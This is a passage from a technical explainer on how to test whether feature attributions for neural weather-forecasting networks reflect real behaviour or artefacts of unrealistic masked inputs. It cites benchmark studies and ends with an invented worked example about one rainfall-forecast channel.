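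An analyst could also replace the tested channel with its values from archived days on which the other channels resemble today's. Rout, Haber and Gaudreault (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Probabilistic Forecasting of Dynamical Systems using Flow Matching*, describe a search of this kind, which retrieves every archived state within a set distance of the current one. They note that it works with few variables but becomes intractable with many, because close matches become too rare.

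One alternative is to train a model that transforms an atmospheric state into Gaussian numbers, adds a small random change and transforms the result back. In a test on a coarse global dataset with grid cells 5.625° wide, starting sets of forecasts from these altered states reduced an error score for the forecast distribution from 35.3 to 13.4. The method was meant to represent forecast uncertainty, not to explain a network, and a good forecast distribution does not prove that heights and temperatures are consistent with each other at every point.

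Both kinds of perturbation change many channels at once. An analyst could estimate a separate score for each channel by running many perturbations and fitting a linear model, as POMELO does for patches. But if the changes in two channels have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of each estimated coefficient is about ten times what it would be without the correlation. The combined effect of the two channels is easier to estimate than the effect of either one alone.

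### Where generators fail

Any error in a generator affects the attribution. In the two-channel example, a sampler that overestimates the correlation as 0.99 would draw values around 1.98 instead of 1.9. The output of a model that uses only channel 2 would then change by 0.02 on average, a fifth of the correct amount. A sampler that underestimates the correlation would produce pairs whose values are too far apart.

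Rare weather is especially difficult for generators. If a generator is trained on thousands of ordinary summer days and only three extreme heat waves, it has little data for inferring which humidity or wind values fit a fourth. It may produce replacement values closer to those of an ordinary day, which would not match the extreme values in the kept channels. Ademi and colleagues leave explaining unusual inputs to future work and warn that their generators might turn such inputs into other unusual inputs. An analyst should therefore test a generator on held-out extremes as well as average days.

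### Removing the lightning from a storm

An expert can sometimes make a meaningful edit by hand. Hilburn and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator*, studied GREMLIN, a network that uses three infrared channels and a lightning map from satellites to estimate what weather radar would show. It could fill gaps where mountains block the radar beam.

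The team set the lightning channel to zero for a thunderstorm. Zero has a clear physical meaning here, because most places have no lightning at any given time. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network, to see which pixels contributed to the radar estimate at one point.

With lightning present, the relevant pixels in all four channels were where the lightning was. When the team removed the lightning data, relevance in the infrared channels moved to sharp changes in cloud-top temperature. This shift is informative because the team had not altered the infrared channels. The lightning channel's loss of relevance was inevitable, since relevance propagation gives any zero input a score of zero. The team found the same two patterns across a wide selection of storms and locations.

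The edited input pairs infrared images of a severe storm with an empty lightning map. This combination may be rare, but it is possible because the satellite instrument misses some flashes. Setting an infrared channel to zero would be much harder to justify.

Hilburn and colleagues also built artificial storms from two smooth shapes, one for the broad cloud top and one for the small dome that a strong updraught pushes above it. They tried thousands of combinations of size, position and sharpness for the two shapes. The network gave its highest radar estimates for sharp edges and a small dome near the edge of the larger cloud, while patterns that looked unphysical tended to produce weak responses. The test measures the effect of a storm's structure, which a forecaster can interpret more easily than the effect of a blank channel. The team cautions that a cleverly designed false storm could still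 fool the network.

### Training with channels missing

A network can learn to handle missing channels if its developers blank random channels in each training sample and add a marker showing which ones are absent. Masked inputs then resemble the training data, and the network has learned outputs for them. When Hase and colleagues trained text classifiers this way, removing the most influential words reduced confidence much less than in ordinary classifiers, though the training made the classifiers slightly less accurate.

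If training minimises squared error, the best output for an input with only the channels S present is E[Y | X_S = x_S], the average outcome given those channels, so the same trade-off applies. For example, if the correct output is x₂, a well-trained network that receives only x₁ = 2 should return 1.9, and removing channel 2 changes the output by only 0.1, as before.

The masks used in training must also match those used in the explanation. A network trained with only one channel masked at a time has not learned to handle inputs with a whole group masked. With a hundred channels, training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. If a network is already in service, its developers would have to train it further, and the explanation would then describe the modified version.

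### Retraining without the channel

The most direct way to avoid a replacement value is to train a new network without the channel and compare its skill with the original's, so the input contains only real data. Hooker and colleagues compared this method with conditional replacement and with shuffling the feature, then training a new model on the shuffled data. All three methods gave similar scores and lowered the importance of two features as the correlation between them rose.

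To see the reason for the similarity, suppose the outcome is x₂ and its correlation with channel 1 is 0.95. The best model without channel 2 has a mean squared error of 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. Conditional replacement in the original model doubles the error to 0.195, because both the real value and the replacement vary around the same prediction. This is why *Disentangled Feature Importance* includes a factor of one half in its definition of conditional importance.

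Hilburn and colleagues used retraining to study GREMLIN, comparing versions with different input channels and versions whose filters covered only one pixel at a time. For the strongest radar echoes, one-pixel networks without lightning data had typical errors as large as 25 dBZ (the unit of radar reflectivity). Adding lightning data reduced this to 15 dBZ, and adding neighbouring pixels as well reduced it to 12 dBZ. Lightning data helped less when the network could also use the spatial pattern of the clouds, so its value depended on the network's design as well as the data.

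Retraining therefore measures how well a new network can perform without a channel, not how the existing network works. The existing network may depend heavily on a channel even if the new one performs almost as well without it. FogNet's retraining test had the same limitation. Retraining also requires at least one training run for each channel or group.

### Gradients without masks

A plain gradient needs no replacement value and takes one backward pass through the network, but it describes only the effect of very small changes to the real input. It can also depend on directions in which real weather never varies. For example, the model x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) has a gradient of (11, −10) even if x₁ − x₂ is constant in real weather.

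An analyst can avoid this by measuring the response to a change that occurs in real data. If x₁ and x₂ always rise together, the relevant slope is the sum of the two gradient components, 11 − 10 = 1. All four models that agreed on real data have the same slope in this direction. For a weather network, the analyst could multiply each component of the gradient by the corresponding difference between two real states and add the products. The sum describes the response to a realistic pattern, but it no longer separates the effects of the individual channels.

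Plain gradients often look noisy, so many researchers use SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input and therefore reintroduces altered inputs. Whether these altered inputs matter depends on how the method is used. Hilburn and colleagues deliberately added very strong noise, with a standard deviation equal to the full range of the scaled inputs, to estimate how large an input area can affect one of GREMLIN's output pixels. They treated the result as a rough picture of that area and warned against interpreting single pixels.

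In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) found that averaging gradient maps point by point also blurs features that the noise has shifted. They studied how the east–west wind at 250 hPa, near the jet stream, affected a Météo-France network's rainfall forecast for Paris. Adding noise to the wind channel moved the high-scoring regions of the gradient map by an average of 10 to 15 km, even when the noise worsened the forecast by less than 1%. For a forecast five hours ahead, the displacement reached about 115 km.

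WassersteinGrad averages the positions instead. It takes the absolute value of each gradient map, rescales the map so that its values add up to 1, and finds the map that requires the least total movement to match all the others:

μ* = argmin over μ of Σᵢ W₂²(μ, μᵢ),

where W₂ measures how far the scores must move to turn one map into another. If two maps have a single peak at 100 km and 140 km, ordinary averaging gives two half-height peaks, while this average gives one peak at 120 km.

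On 100 heavy-rain events, the new maps changed far less than SmoothGrad's when the input changed slightly. One measure of instability fell by a factor of about 21. Faithfulness improved much less. At five hours, it was 0.762, compared with 0.757 for SmoothGrad, with standard errors of about 0.017. The method took roughly twice as long as SmoothGrad.

The maps are more stable, but the inputs are still unrealistic. The noise had a standard deviation of 20% of the difference between the highest and lowest input values. If the wind ranged over 100 m/s, neighbouring cells 2.5 km apart would get independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 m/s, while every other channel stayed unchanged. Essafouri and colleagues acknowledge that this noise is physically uninformed. Rescaling each map to sum to 1 also removes the channel's overall strength. The basic method can therefore show where in the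 wind field the forecast is sensitive, but not whether wind matters more than temperature.

### Networks that score each channel separately

Another approach is to build a network whose explanation scores are part of the prediction. Narayanan and Bergen use prototypes, which are small patterns taken from real training examples. Their network processes each channel separately and measures how closely the channel resembles its prototypes. It multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds the results to choose a class. A channel's contribution to this sum is its explanation score, so the analyst does not need to mask anything.

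They tested the design on artificial images of digits, on land-use classification from 13 satellite bands, and on phases of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical storms that moves eastward over several weeks.

| Task | Standard network | Prototypes shared across channels | Prototypes for each channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial digits | 93.7% | 68.5% | 97.8% |
| Madden–Julian phase | 52.5% | 51.5% | 55.3% |
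| Land use | 94.5% | 93.2% | 92.6% |

In the digit task, one channel was known to be irrelevant, and the class determined which of the other two mattered. The learned weights followed this rule. When Narayanan and Bergen added a channel of random noise to the tropical data and retrained the network, the weights for that channel stayed close to zero.

The noise channel was independent of the others, so this test does not show how the network treats redundant channels. The network's training includes a penalty that favours few nonzero weights. As with the Lasso regression described earlier, such a penalty can push the weight of one of two similar channels to near zero. That weight would then mean only that the network did not need the second channel.

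The design also limits what the network can learn. Because the network combines the channels only in the final weighted sum, it cannot compare air and sea temperature at each point unless the developers supply the difference as another channel. The explanations also apply only to the network's own predictions, not to those of a network already in use. Narayanan and Bergen added prototypes to a land-use network that they had already trained. Accuracy was 87.0% with the original layers frozen and 91.7% when they allowed those layers to change, but changing the layers meant that the explanation no longer described the original network.

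## Checking whether an attribution is an artefact

Conditional samplers and generators make impossible inputs less common but do not rule them out, and most published attributions use simpler replacements. Once a channel has a score, an analyst can test whether it reflects how the network uses real weather or how it reacts to an unrealistic input. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least compute, which need only the altered inputs, and leave until last those that require training new networks.

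### Distance from real weather

The first step is to compare the altered inputs with real ones, using all the linked channels together. Testing one channel at a time can't detect shuffling, because shuffling only moves values from one sample to another and leaves the channel's histogram unchanged.

The Mahalanobis distance from the two-channel example extends to any number of channels. For a vector x of linked channels at one grid point, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ estimated from the training data,

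d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The analyst calculates d² for real days left out of that estimate, finds the value that 1% of them exceed, and calculates the share of altered inputs that exceed it. The inputs pass if that share is near 1%. If it is 40%, much of the score comes from combinations that real weather almost never produces.

Whole maps contain too many numbers for this formula. The rainfall network for China takes 388,531 numbers a day, and a covariance matrix estimated from fewer samples than variables has no inverse. Working at one grid point, with 11 channels, avoids this problem but misses unrealistic patterns across the map. Distances in a network's internal features, like those in the hair-colour experiment, cover the whole image, but those features may leave out the relation that the mask broke.

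One check is to train a separate classifier to tell altered inputs from real ones and test it on new samples. If two Gaussian channels have a correlation of 0.95 and one is shuffled, the best possible classifier is right more than 80% of the time. An accuracy of 50% means that the classifier could not tell the inputs apart, although a better one might.

Plotting each day's score against its distance also helps. If a few days with very large distances account for most of the average score, the analyst should recalculate the ranking without them. A large drop in rank suggests an artefact but does not prove one, because days with extreme values tend to have both larger distances and larger genuine effects.

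### Broken physical relations

The analyst should also run each physical check on the original inputs, because real data are not perfectly balanced either. If the dew point exceeds the temperature in 0.1% of real grid cells and 6% of masked cells, masking caused nearly all the violations in the masked cells.

Averages over the whole atmosphere can hide a local contradiction. The hydrostatic mismatch described earlier, averaged over twelve layers, ranges from about 83 to 145 m² s⁻² in ERA5. Suppose it is 110 on some day and an analyst changes the 850 hPa temperature by 10 K everywhere. The mean temperature of the layer from 850 to 700 hPa is now wrong by about 5 K, more than COSMO's weather-balloon check allows for slightly deeper layers. But the twelve-layer average rises only to about 141, still within the ERA5 range. The check should therefore cover the layers next to the altered channel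 separately.

A failed check shows that the input is impossible, but the contradiction may not have affected the score. To test whether it did, the analyst can make the variables consistent, for example by lowering the dew point along with the temperature, and run the network again. This removes more of the original data, so the average error should not fall if missing information is the only problem. If it does fall, the contradiction probably inflated the score.

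### Confidence on occluded inputs

Another approach uses the output of the network under test. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) propose the "reference out-of-model-scope" (R-OMS) score in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. It rates a replacement method by how confident a classifier remains when that method fills in the occluded parts of an image. A large loss of confidence suggests that the altered images lie outside the range the model can handle. The score needs no model of the data, which makes it convenient for comparing many replacements.

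However, a model can be highly confident about an unrealistic input. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* reports that a black rectangle over part of some farmland in an aerial photograph raised the classifier's confidence in "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. The flood network likewise labelled random noise as water. Confidence can also fall for a good reason, when a replacement removes evidence that the model needs, whereas a slight blur would score well because it removes almost nothing.

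The score also requires a class probability, which a network that forecasts rainfall in millimetres does not output. The analyst can use the disagreement between several trained networks as a rough substitute.

### Other replacements and other seeds

Before comparing replacements, the analyst should repeat the calculation on the same network. If the scores change, the method needs more samples. In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) found that SHAP maps for 460 grid cells changed from run to run with 1,000 or 5,000 model evaluations per map and became stable at 10,000.

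The next step is to repeat the attribution with a second replacement. If a score changes sign or its rank changes a lot, the score depends on the replacement. Both replacements should be marginal or both conditional, because marginal and conditional scores can differ widely even when neither contains an error.

Finally, the analyst trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and compares their occlusion scores. An occlusion score is the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the altered one. If two networks give the same output for the real input but have different scores, their outputs for the altered input must differ. Two accurate networks would give similar outputs for the altered input if it were typical of the training data. A wide spread of scores among equally skilful networks is therefore strong evidence that the training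 data do not constrain the model's output for the altered inputs.

Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence. Networks with the same design and training data can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Scores change when the same calculation is repeated | Too few samples |
| Scores change sign with a similar replacement | The replacement is acting as evidence |
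| Networks agree on real inputs but not on altered ones | The score depends on extrapolation |
| Replacing more channels does less harm | A contradiction between channels inflated the score |
| Scores hold across replacements and seeds, but physical checks fail | The contradiction may be harmless, or all the tests may share a fault |

### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers often judge an attribution with a deletion test like the one in the flood study, which overwrites the highest-scoring parts of the input first. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the parts in the same order. In both tests, a fast change in the model's output counts as evidence that the attribution is faithful. But every step of both tests alters the input, so the tests can have the same fault as the attribution.

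Such a test can fail completely on the model x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂). Occlusion with zero gave x₂ a score of +20 at the input (2, 2). A deletion test that also uses zeros will measure a rise of 20 and confirm the score, although the score has no bearing on real data.

To measure this effect, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, built image networks and set all the weights by hand, because they could not rely on training to produce a network that used the intended features. In one trial, a trained network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring objects in the centre of the image that they had intended it to use.

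The main task is to name the colour that covers the most pixels among several patches on a plain background. The network's first layers detect exact colours and its later layers count the pixels of each, so every pixel in a patch matters equally. A second version of the network has extra channels that activate only for colours outside the designed set and feed into the count through random connections. These channels therefore affect the output only when a test inserts a new colour. Zhang and colleagues call this the "unseen data effect".

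They ranked attribution methods by how closely they matched the known answer, and again by each of three perturbation tests. The third test, Sensitivity-N, compares the summed attribution scores of a set of pixels with the change in output when those pixels are removed. The table gives the correlation between each test's ranking and the ranking based on the known answer.

| Test | Without unseen data effect | With unseen data effect |
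|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the effect switched on, the insertion ranking had almost no relation to the truth. Even without it, the correlation was only 0.42, so unfamiliar inputs are not the test's only weakness. The drop depends on how strongly the designers made the network react to new colours, so it does not predict how large the problem is in a trained weather model.

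In the same experiment, a small error in the replacement colour changed the result. The background was a very dark grey (20 out of 255 in each colour channel). Occlusion passed the researchers' faithfulness threshold when it used this grey as the replacement and failed when it used black.

### Redrawing the image instead of deleting pixels

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, tried to fix the deletion test. They first showed that deleting, blurring or averaging randomly chosen pixels can change a classifier's prediction even when most of the image is still visible. A test that counts any change in prediction can therefore give good scores to random attribution maps too.

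Their version takes the highest-scoring 10% to 50% of an image and uses Stable Diffusion to redraw those parts as the classifier's second-choice class. The attribution gets credit only if the classifier switches to that class. The credit also depends on whether a new attribution map for that class highlights the redrawn parts or areas that already supported it.

Cohen and colleagues compared the tests by scoring, from 0 to 1, how well each one separated real attribution methods from random maps.

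| Test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blur pixels | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Channel mean | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Redraw | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Redrawing gave the best separation for the three convolutional networks, but blurring did slightly better for the transformer. For the convolutional networks, the older tests ranked SmoothGrad first, while redrawing ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad first. All three methods are based on gradients.

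A test must clearly separate real attribution maps from random ones, but doing so does not prove that it ranks the real methods correctly. Redrawing works on patches 16 pixels wide, which may favour methods that produce smooth maps. In a user study with 656 responses, the 22 participants strongly preferred the maps that the new test ranked highest. However, they were judging which map looked sensible, and a sensible-looking map can still misrepresent the network.

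The test works only for classes that Stable Diffusion can draw recognisably. For ResNet and VGG, there were 661 of these. A rainfall forecast is an amount rather than a class, so a weather version of the test would need a target amount, such as 5 mm instead of 12 mm, and a generator that can produce a physically consistent atmosphere leading to it.

### How reliable are the metrics?

The remote-sensing study with the black rectangle also tests the metrics themselves. It adds slight or severe disturbances to the images or to the network's weights. A reliable metric should hardly change after a slight disturbance and should get worse after a severe one. The study tests ten metrics this way on three land-cover datasets and scores each metric's reliability from 0 to 1.

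The two faithfulness metrics scored 0.56 and 0.60. The best metric, at 0.79, measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. One reason for the low scores is that a land-cover class often fills much of an image, so deleting some pixels leaves plenty of evidence for the class. In one farmland image, deleting the most relevant 10% of pixels left the classifier's confidence at 0.98, and deleting half the pixels left it at 0.64.

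For one deletion metric, the study compared replacements and removal orders on images with ten spectral bands.

| Replacement | Order of removal | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Least relevant first | 0.75 |
| Mean | Most relevant first | 0.64 |
| Black | Most relevant first | 0.61 |
| Uniform noise | Most relevant first | 0.58 |

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* recommends removing the least relevant parts of the input first and replacing them with the mean. The order of removal made more difference than the replacement value. Removing the least relevant parts first keeps the important evidence for longer, so more of the test uses inputs that the network can still classify.

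The metric barely separated real explanations from random ones. On the ten-band images, random maps scored 0.44 and the five real methods scored between 0.48 and 0.59. On two of the datasets, random maps had the best average score on the stability metrics, because their overall pattern of values hardly changes when someone adds noise to the image. The study therefore warns that "reliability alone does not imply validity".

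### 360 networks with a known answer

A synthetic task avoids this difficulty because its designer knows what each input contributes. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes built such a benchmark from maps of sea-surface temperature, and Krell and colleagues extended it to study correlation. Each map has 460 ocean cells. The output is

F(x) = Σ Cᵢ(xᵢ),

where Cᵢ is a separate, randomly generated curve made of straight segments. The correct attribution for cell i is Cᵢ(xᵢ), measured against a map of zeros.

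But this answer describes the formula, not the network trained to imitate it. For a related benchmark in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a network on 450,000 images of circles and squares to reach an accuracy just above 99%. They argue that the comparison is fair only if the network has learned the formula almost perfectly. Krell and colleagues asked when that assumption fails.

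They took the correlations between cells in real monthly data and strengthened them in nine steps, each time mixing in a matrix of ones:

Σₖ = (1 − wₖ) Σₖ₋₁ + wₖ × (matrix of ones),

with weights from 0.1 to 0.9. The effect accumulates quickly. Two cells that were uncorrelated in the real data have a correlation of 0.10 after the first step, 0.85 after the fifth, 0.94 after the sixth and 0.9996 after the ninth. For each of the nine levels, the team made training sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million maps, and trained ten networks on each. This gave 360 networks, which differed within each set of ten only in their random starting weights.

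The team explained 100 validation maps per network with SHAP and with Input × Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient. Stronger correlation did not reduce average agreement with the correct attribution, and at first raised it, but it widened the spread. With 1,000 training maps, the spread grew sharply from the sixth correlation level, so some attributions matched the correct one closely and others poorly. With 1 million maps, agreement was high at every level.

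The more closely networks agreed with each other, the more closely they tended to agree with the truth, and the relation was roughly linear. This supports using several seeds as a check when the truth is unknown, at least for similar data and networks.

Krell and colleagues calculated two faithfulness scores to find the cause of the spread. For the first, they set 50 random cells to zero, repeated this 30 times, and correlated the change in output with the summed attributions of those cells. For the second, they changed one cell at a time to each of five typical values. Neither score fell much as correlation increased. They concluded that the attributions remained about as faithful as before, and that the networks had learned different functions.

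### Does this contradict the extrapolation argument?

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou blame misleading scores on extrapolation, while Krell and colleagues blame what the networks learned. These explanations overlap, because networks that reproduce the target almost perfectly on realistic maps can differ substantially only on unrealistic maps, which are the maps SHAP evaluates them on. Gradients depend on the same differences, because they include slopes in directions in which real maps hardly vary. Networks trained on the smallest datasets were less accurate, so they probably also differed somewhat on realistic maps.

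The steady faithfulness scores cannot distinguish between the explanations, because computing either score involves perturbing the input. Setting 50 cells to zero in a map whose cells are strongly correlated creates a map unlike the training data. A high score therefore means that the attributions predict how the network responds to such maps, but it may respond differently to real ones.

Impossible inputs also do much less harm in the benchmark because its target function is additive. Replacing one cell changes only that cell's term, so a network that has learned the function well can give the right answer even for an impossible map. Zero was also both the mean of every cell and the reference for the correct attribution, so replacing a cell with zero made exactly the comparison that defines the correct attribution. Weather models rarely have such a suitable replacement value, and their channels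 interact.

The scores agreed substantially better with the truth when the team scored squares of 2 × 2 cells instead of single cells, which suggests that networks had mainly divided the credit differently among neighbouring cells. Scoring each square directly gave almost the same result as adding up the scores of its four cells. The team takes this as a sign that correlation had not corrupted SHAP.

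But for an additive function, the two calculations agree on any input, realistic or not. In the earlier example, the separate SHAP values of 22 and −20 are each arbitrary, but they also add up to the correct group score of 2. In FogNet, where the pieces interact, scores for groups differed greatly from scores for their parts. Krell and colleagues note that their results may depend on the additive target and on the type of network.

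The benchmark is therefore good evidence that one network's attribution can be a poor guide to the process behind the data, even when the network is accurate. But it does little to show that impossible inputs are harmless in a network whose channels interact.

### A chaotic system with known equations

In August 2026, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested attributions on a target that is not additive. The Lorenz-63 system is a much simplified model of convection with three variables:

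dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The system's state circles one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. The team trained a small network to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead, and the forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data.

Because the equations are known, the team could calculate how a small change in each variable affects the later state. They used these derivatives to build three references. The first is the derivative itself, for comparison with gradient maps. The second multiplies the derivative by the current state, to match Input × Gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation. The third adds up derivatives along a path from the mean state, to match Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

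Each family of methods agreed best with its own reference. The sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with those of the matching reference, except for one variant of relevance propagation. When methods from one of the two attribution families were compared with the other family's reference, the correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. A method can therefore appear to fail only because the analyst compared it with a reference that answers a different question.

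The Shapley values did well even though combining today's value of one variable with the mean of another usually gives a state that the system never reaches. Such states evidently did little harm overall in this small, smooth system. The Lorenz equations also give a correct next state from any starting point, including those the system never reaches, but there is no correct next state for an atmosphere whose heights and temperatures are inconsistent with each other.

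Forecast skill was a poor guide to explanation quality. For six of the seven methods, agreement with the matching reference was worst in the stable parts of the lobes, where the forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still forecast well. In the unstable region between the lobes, small mistakes grow fast, so training has to correct them. A gradient is an exact property of the network, so a mismatch between a gradient map and its reference is a fault in what the network learned, not an artefact of masking.

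Physics-based weather models can provide approximate references of the same kind. Higgs and colleagues cite a comparison by Tian and colleagues (2026) in which GraphCast's sensitivities to moisture were about ten times too large, even though the calculation was numerically exact. They also cite a more encouraging case, in which the same narrow band of moisture was the main influence on a storm over the Bay of Biscay in both an AI model and a physics-based one.

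Higgs and colleagues warn that ordinary faithfulness tests break physical balances when they change features independently, and suggest perturbing physically coherent groups of features instead. They add that nobody has yet measured how much unrealistic inputs distort attributions in realistic Earth system models.

### One channel from start to finish

In this invented example, a network forecasts the next day's rainfall with a typical error of 4.0 mm. An analyst replaces the 850 hPa temperature with its average for the calendar day, and the error rises by 1.8 mm, the largest increase for any of the network's 20 channels. The analyst wants to report that the network relies on this temperature more than on any other input. The "temperature and height group" in the table contains the temperatures and heights at all levels.

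| Check | Result | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the channel alone | Every new value is within the observed range | Says nothing about combinations |
| Joint distance at each grid point | 46% of masked cells exceed a limit that 1% of real cells exceed | Fail |
| Height against temperature, 850–700 hPa | 45% of masked cells break a limit that 1% of real cells break | Fail |
| Repeat of the same calculation | Rise of 1.8 mm again | Pass; the replacement is fixed, so no sampling noise |
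| Same date in another year | Rise of 2.1 mm | Pass, but this replacement has the same physical fault |
| Temperature and height group, same date in another year | Rise of 0.9 mm | Replacing more data does less harm |
| Five networks with errors of 3.9 to 4.1 mm, calendar-day average | Rises of 0.3, 0.6, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.1 mm | Fail |
| The same five networks, group replaced | Rises of 0.8 to 1.0 mm | Pass |
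| Spread of the five forecasts | 0.5 mm on real days, 2.9 mm on masked days | The single-channel score depends on extrapolation |
| New networks trained without the channel | Average rise of 0.05 mm | Other channels can supply nearly all its information |

A deletion test with the same calendar-day averages would have added nothing, because its first step repeats the original calculation.

The analyst should not report the first-place ranking. The strongest evidence against it is that replacing one temperature map did more than twice as much harm as replacing the whole group in the same way. A network that really used the temperature difference between levels could also show this pattern, because changing one level distorts that difference more than changing them all. But if that were the explanation, five equally accurate networks should respond similarly, whereas their single-channel scores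 differ by a factor of ten.

The analyst can report the group result, which is that replacing the temperatures and heights together raises the error by about 0.9 mm in all five networks. The replaced values still conflict with the wind and humidity channels, so the analyst should publish the group's distance and balance checks alongside the score. The data do not determine how to divide the 0.9 mm among the levels. The original 1.8 mm is valid only as an estimate of how much this particular network's error will rise if the 850 hPa temperature feed fails and the software fills the gap with the calendar-day average.
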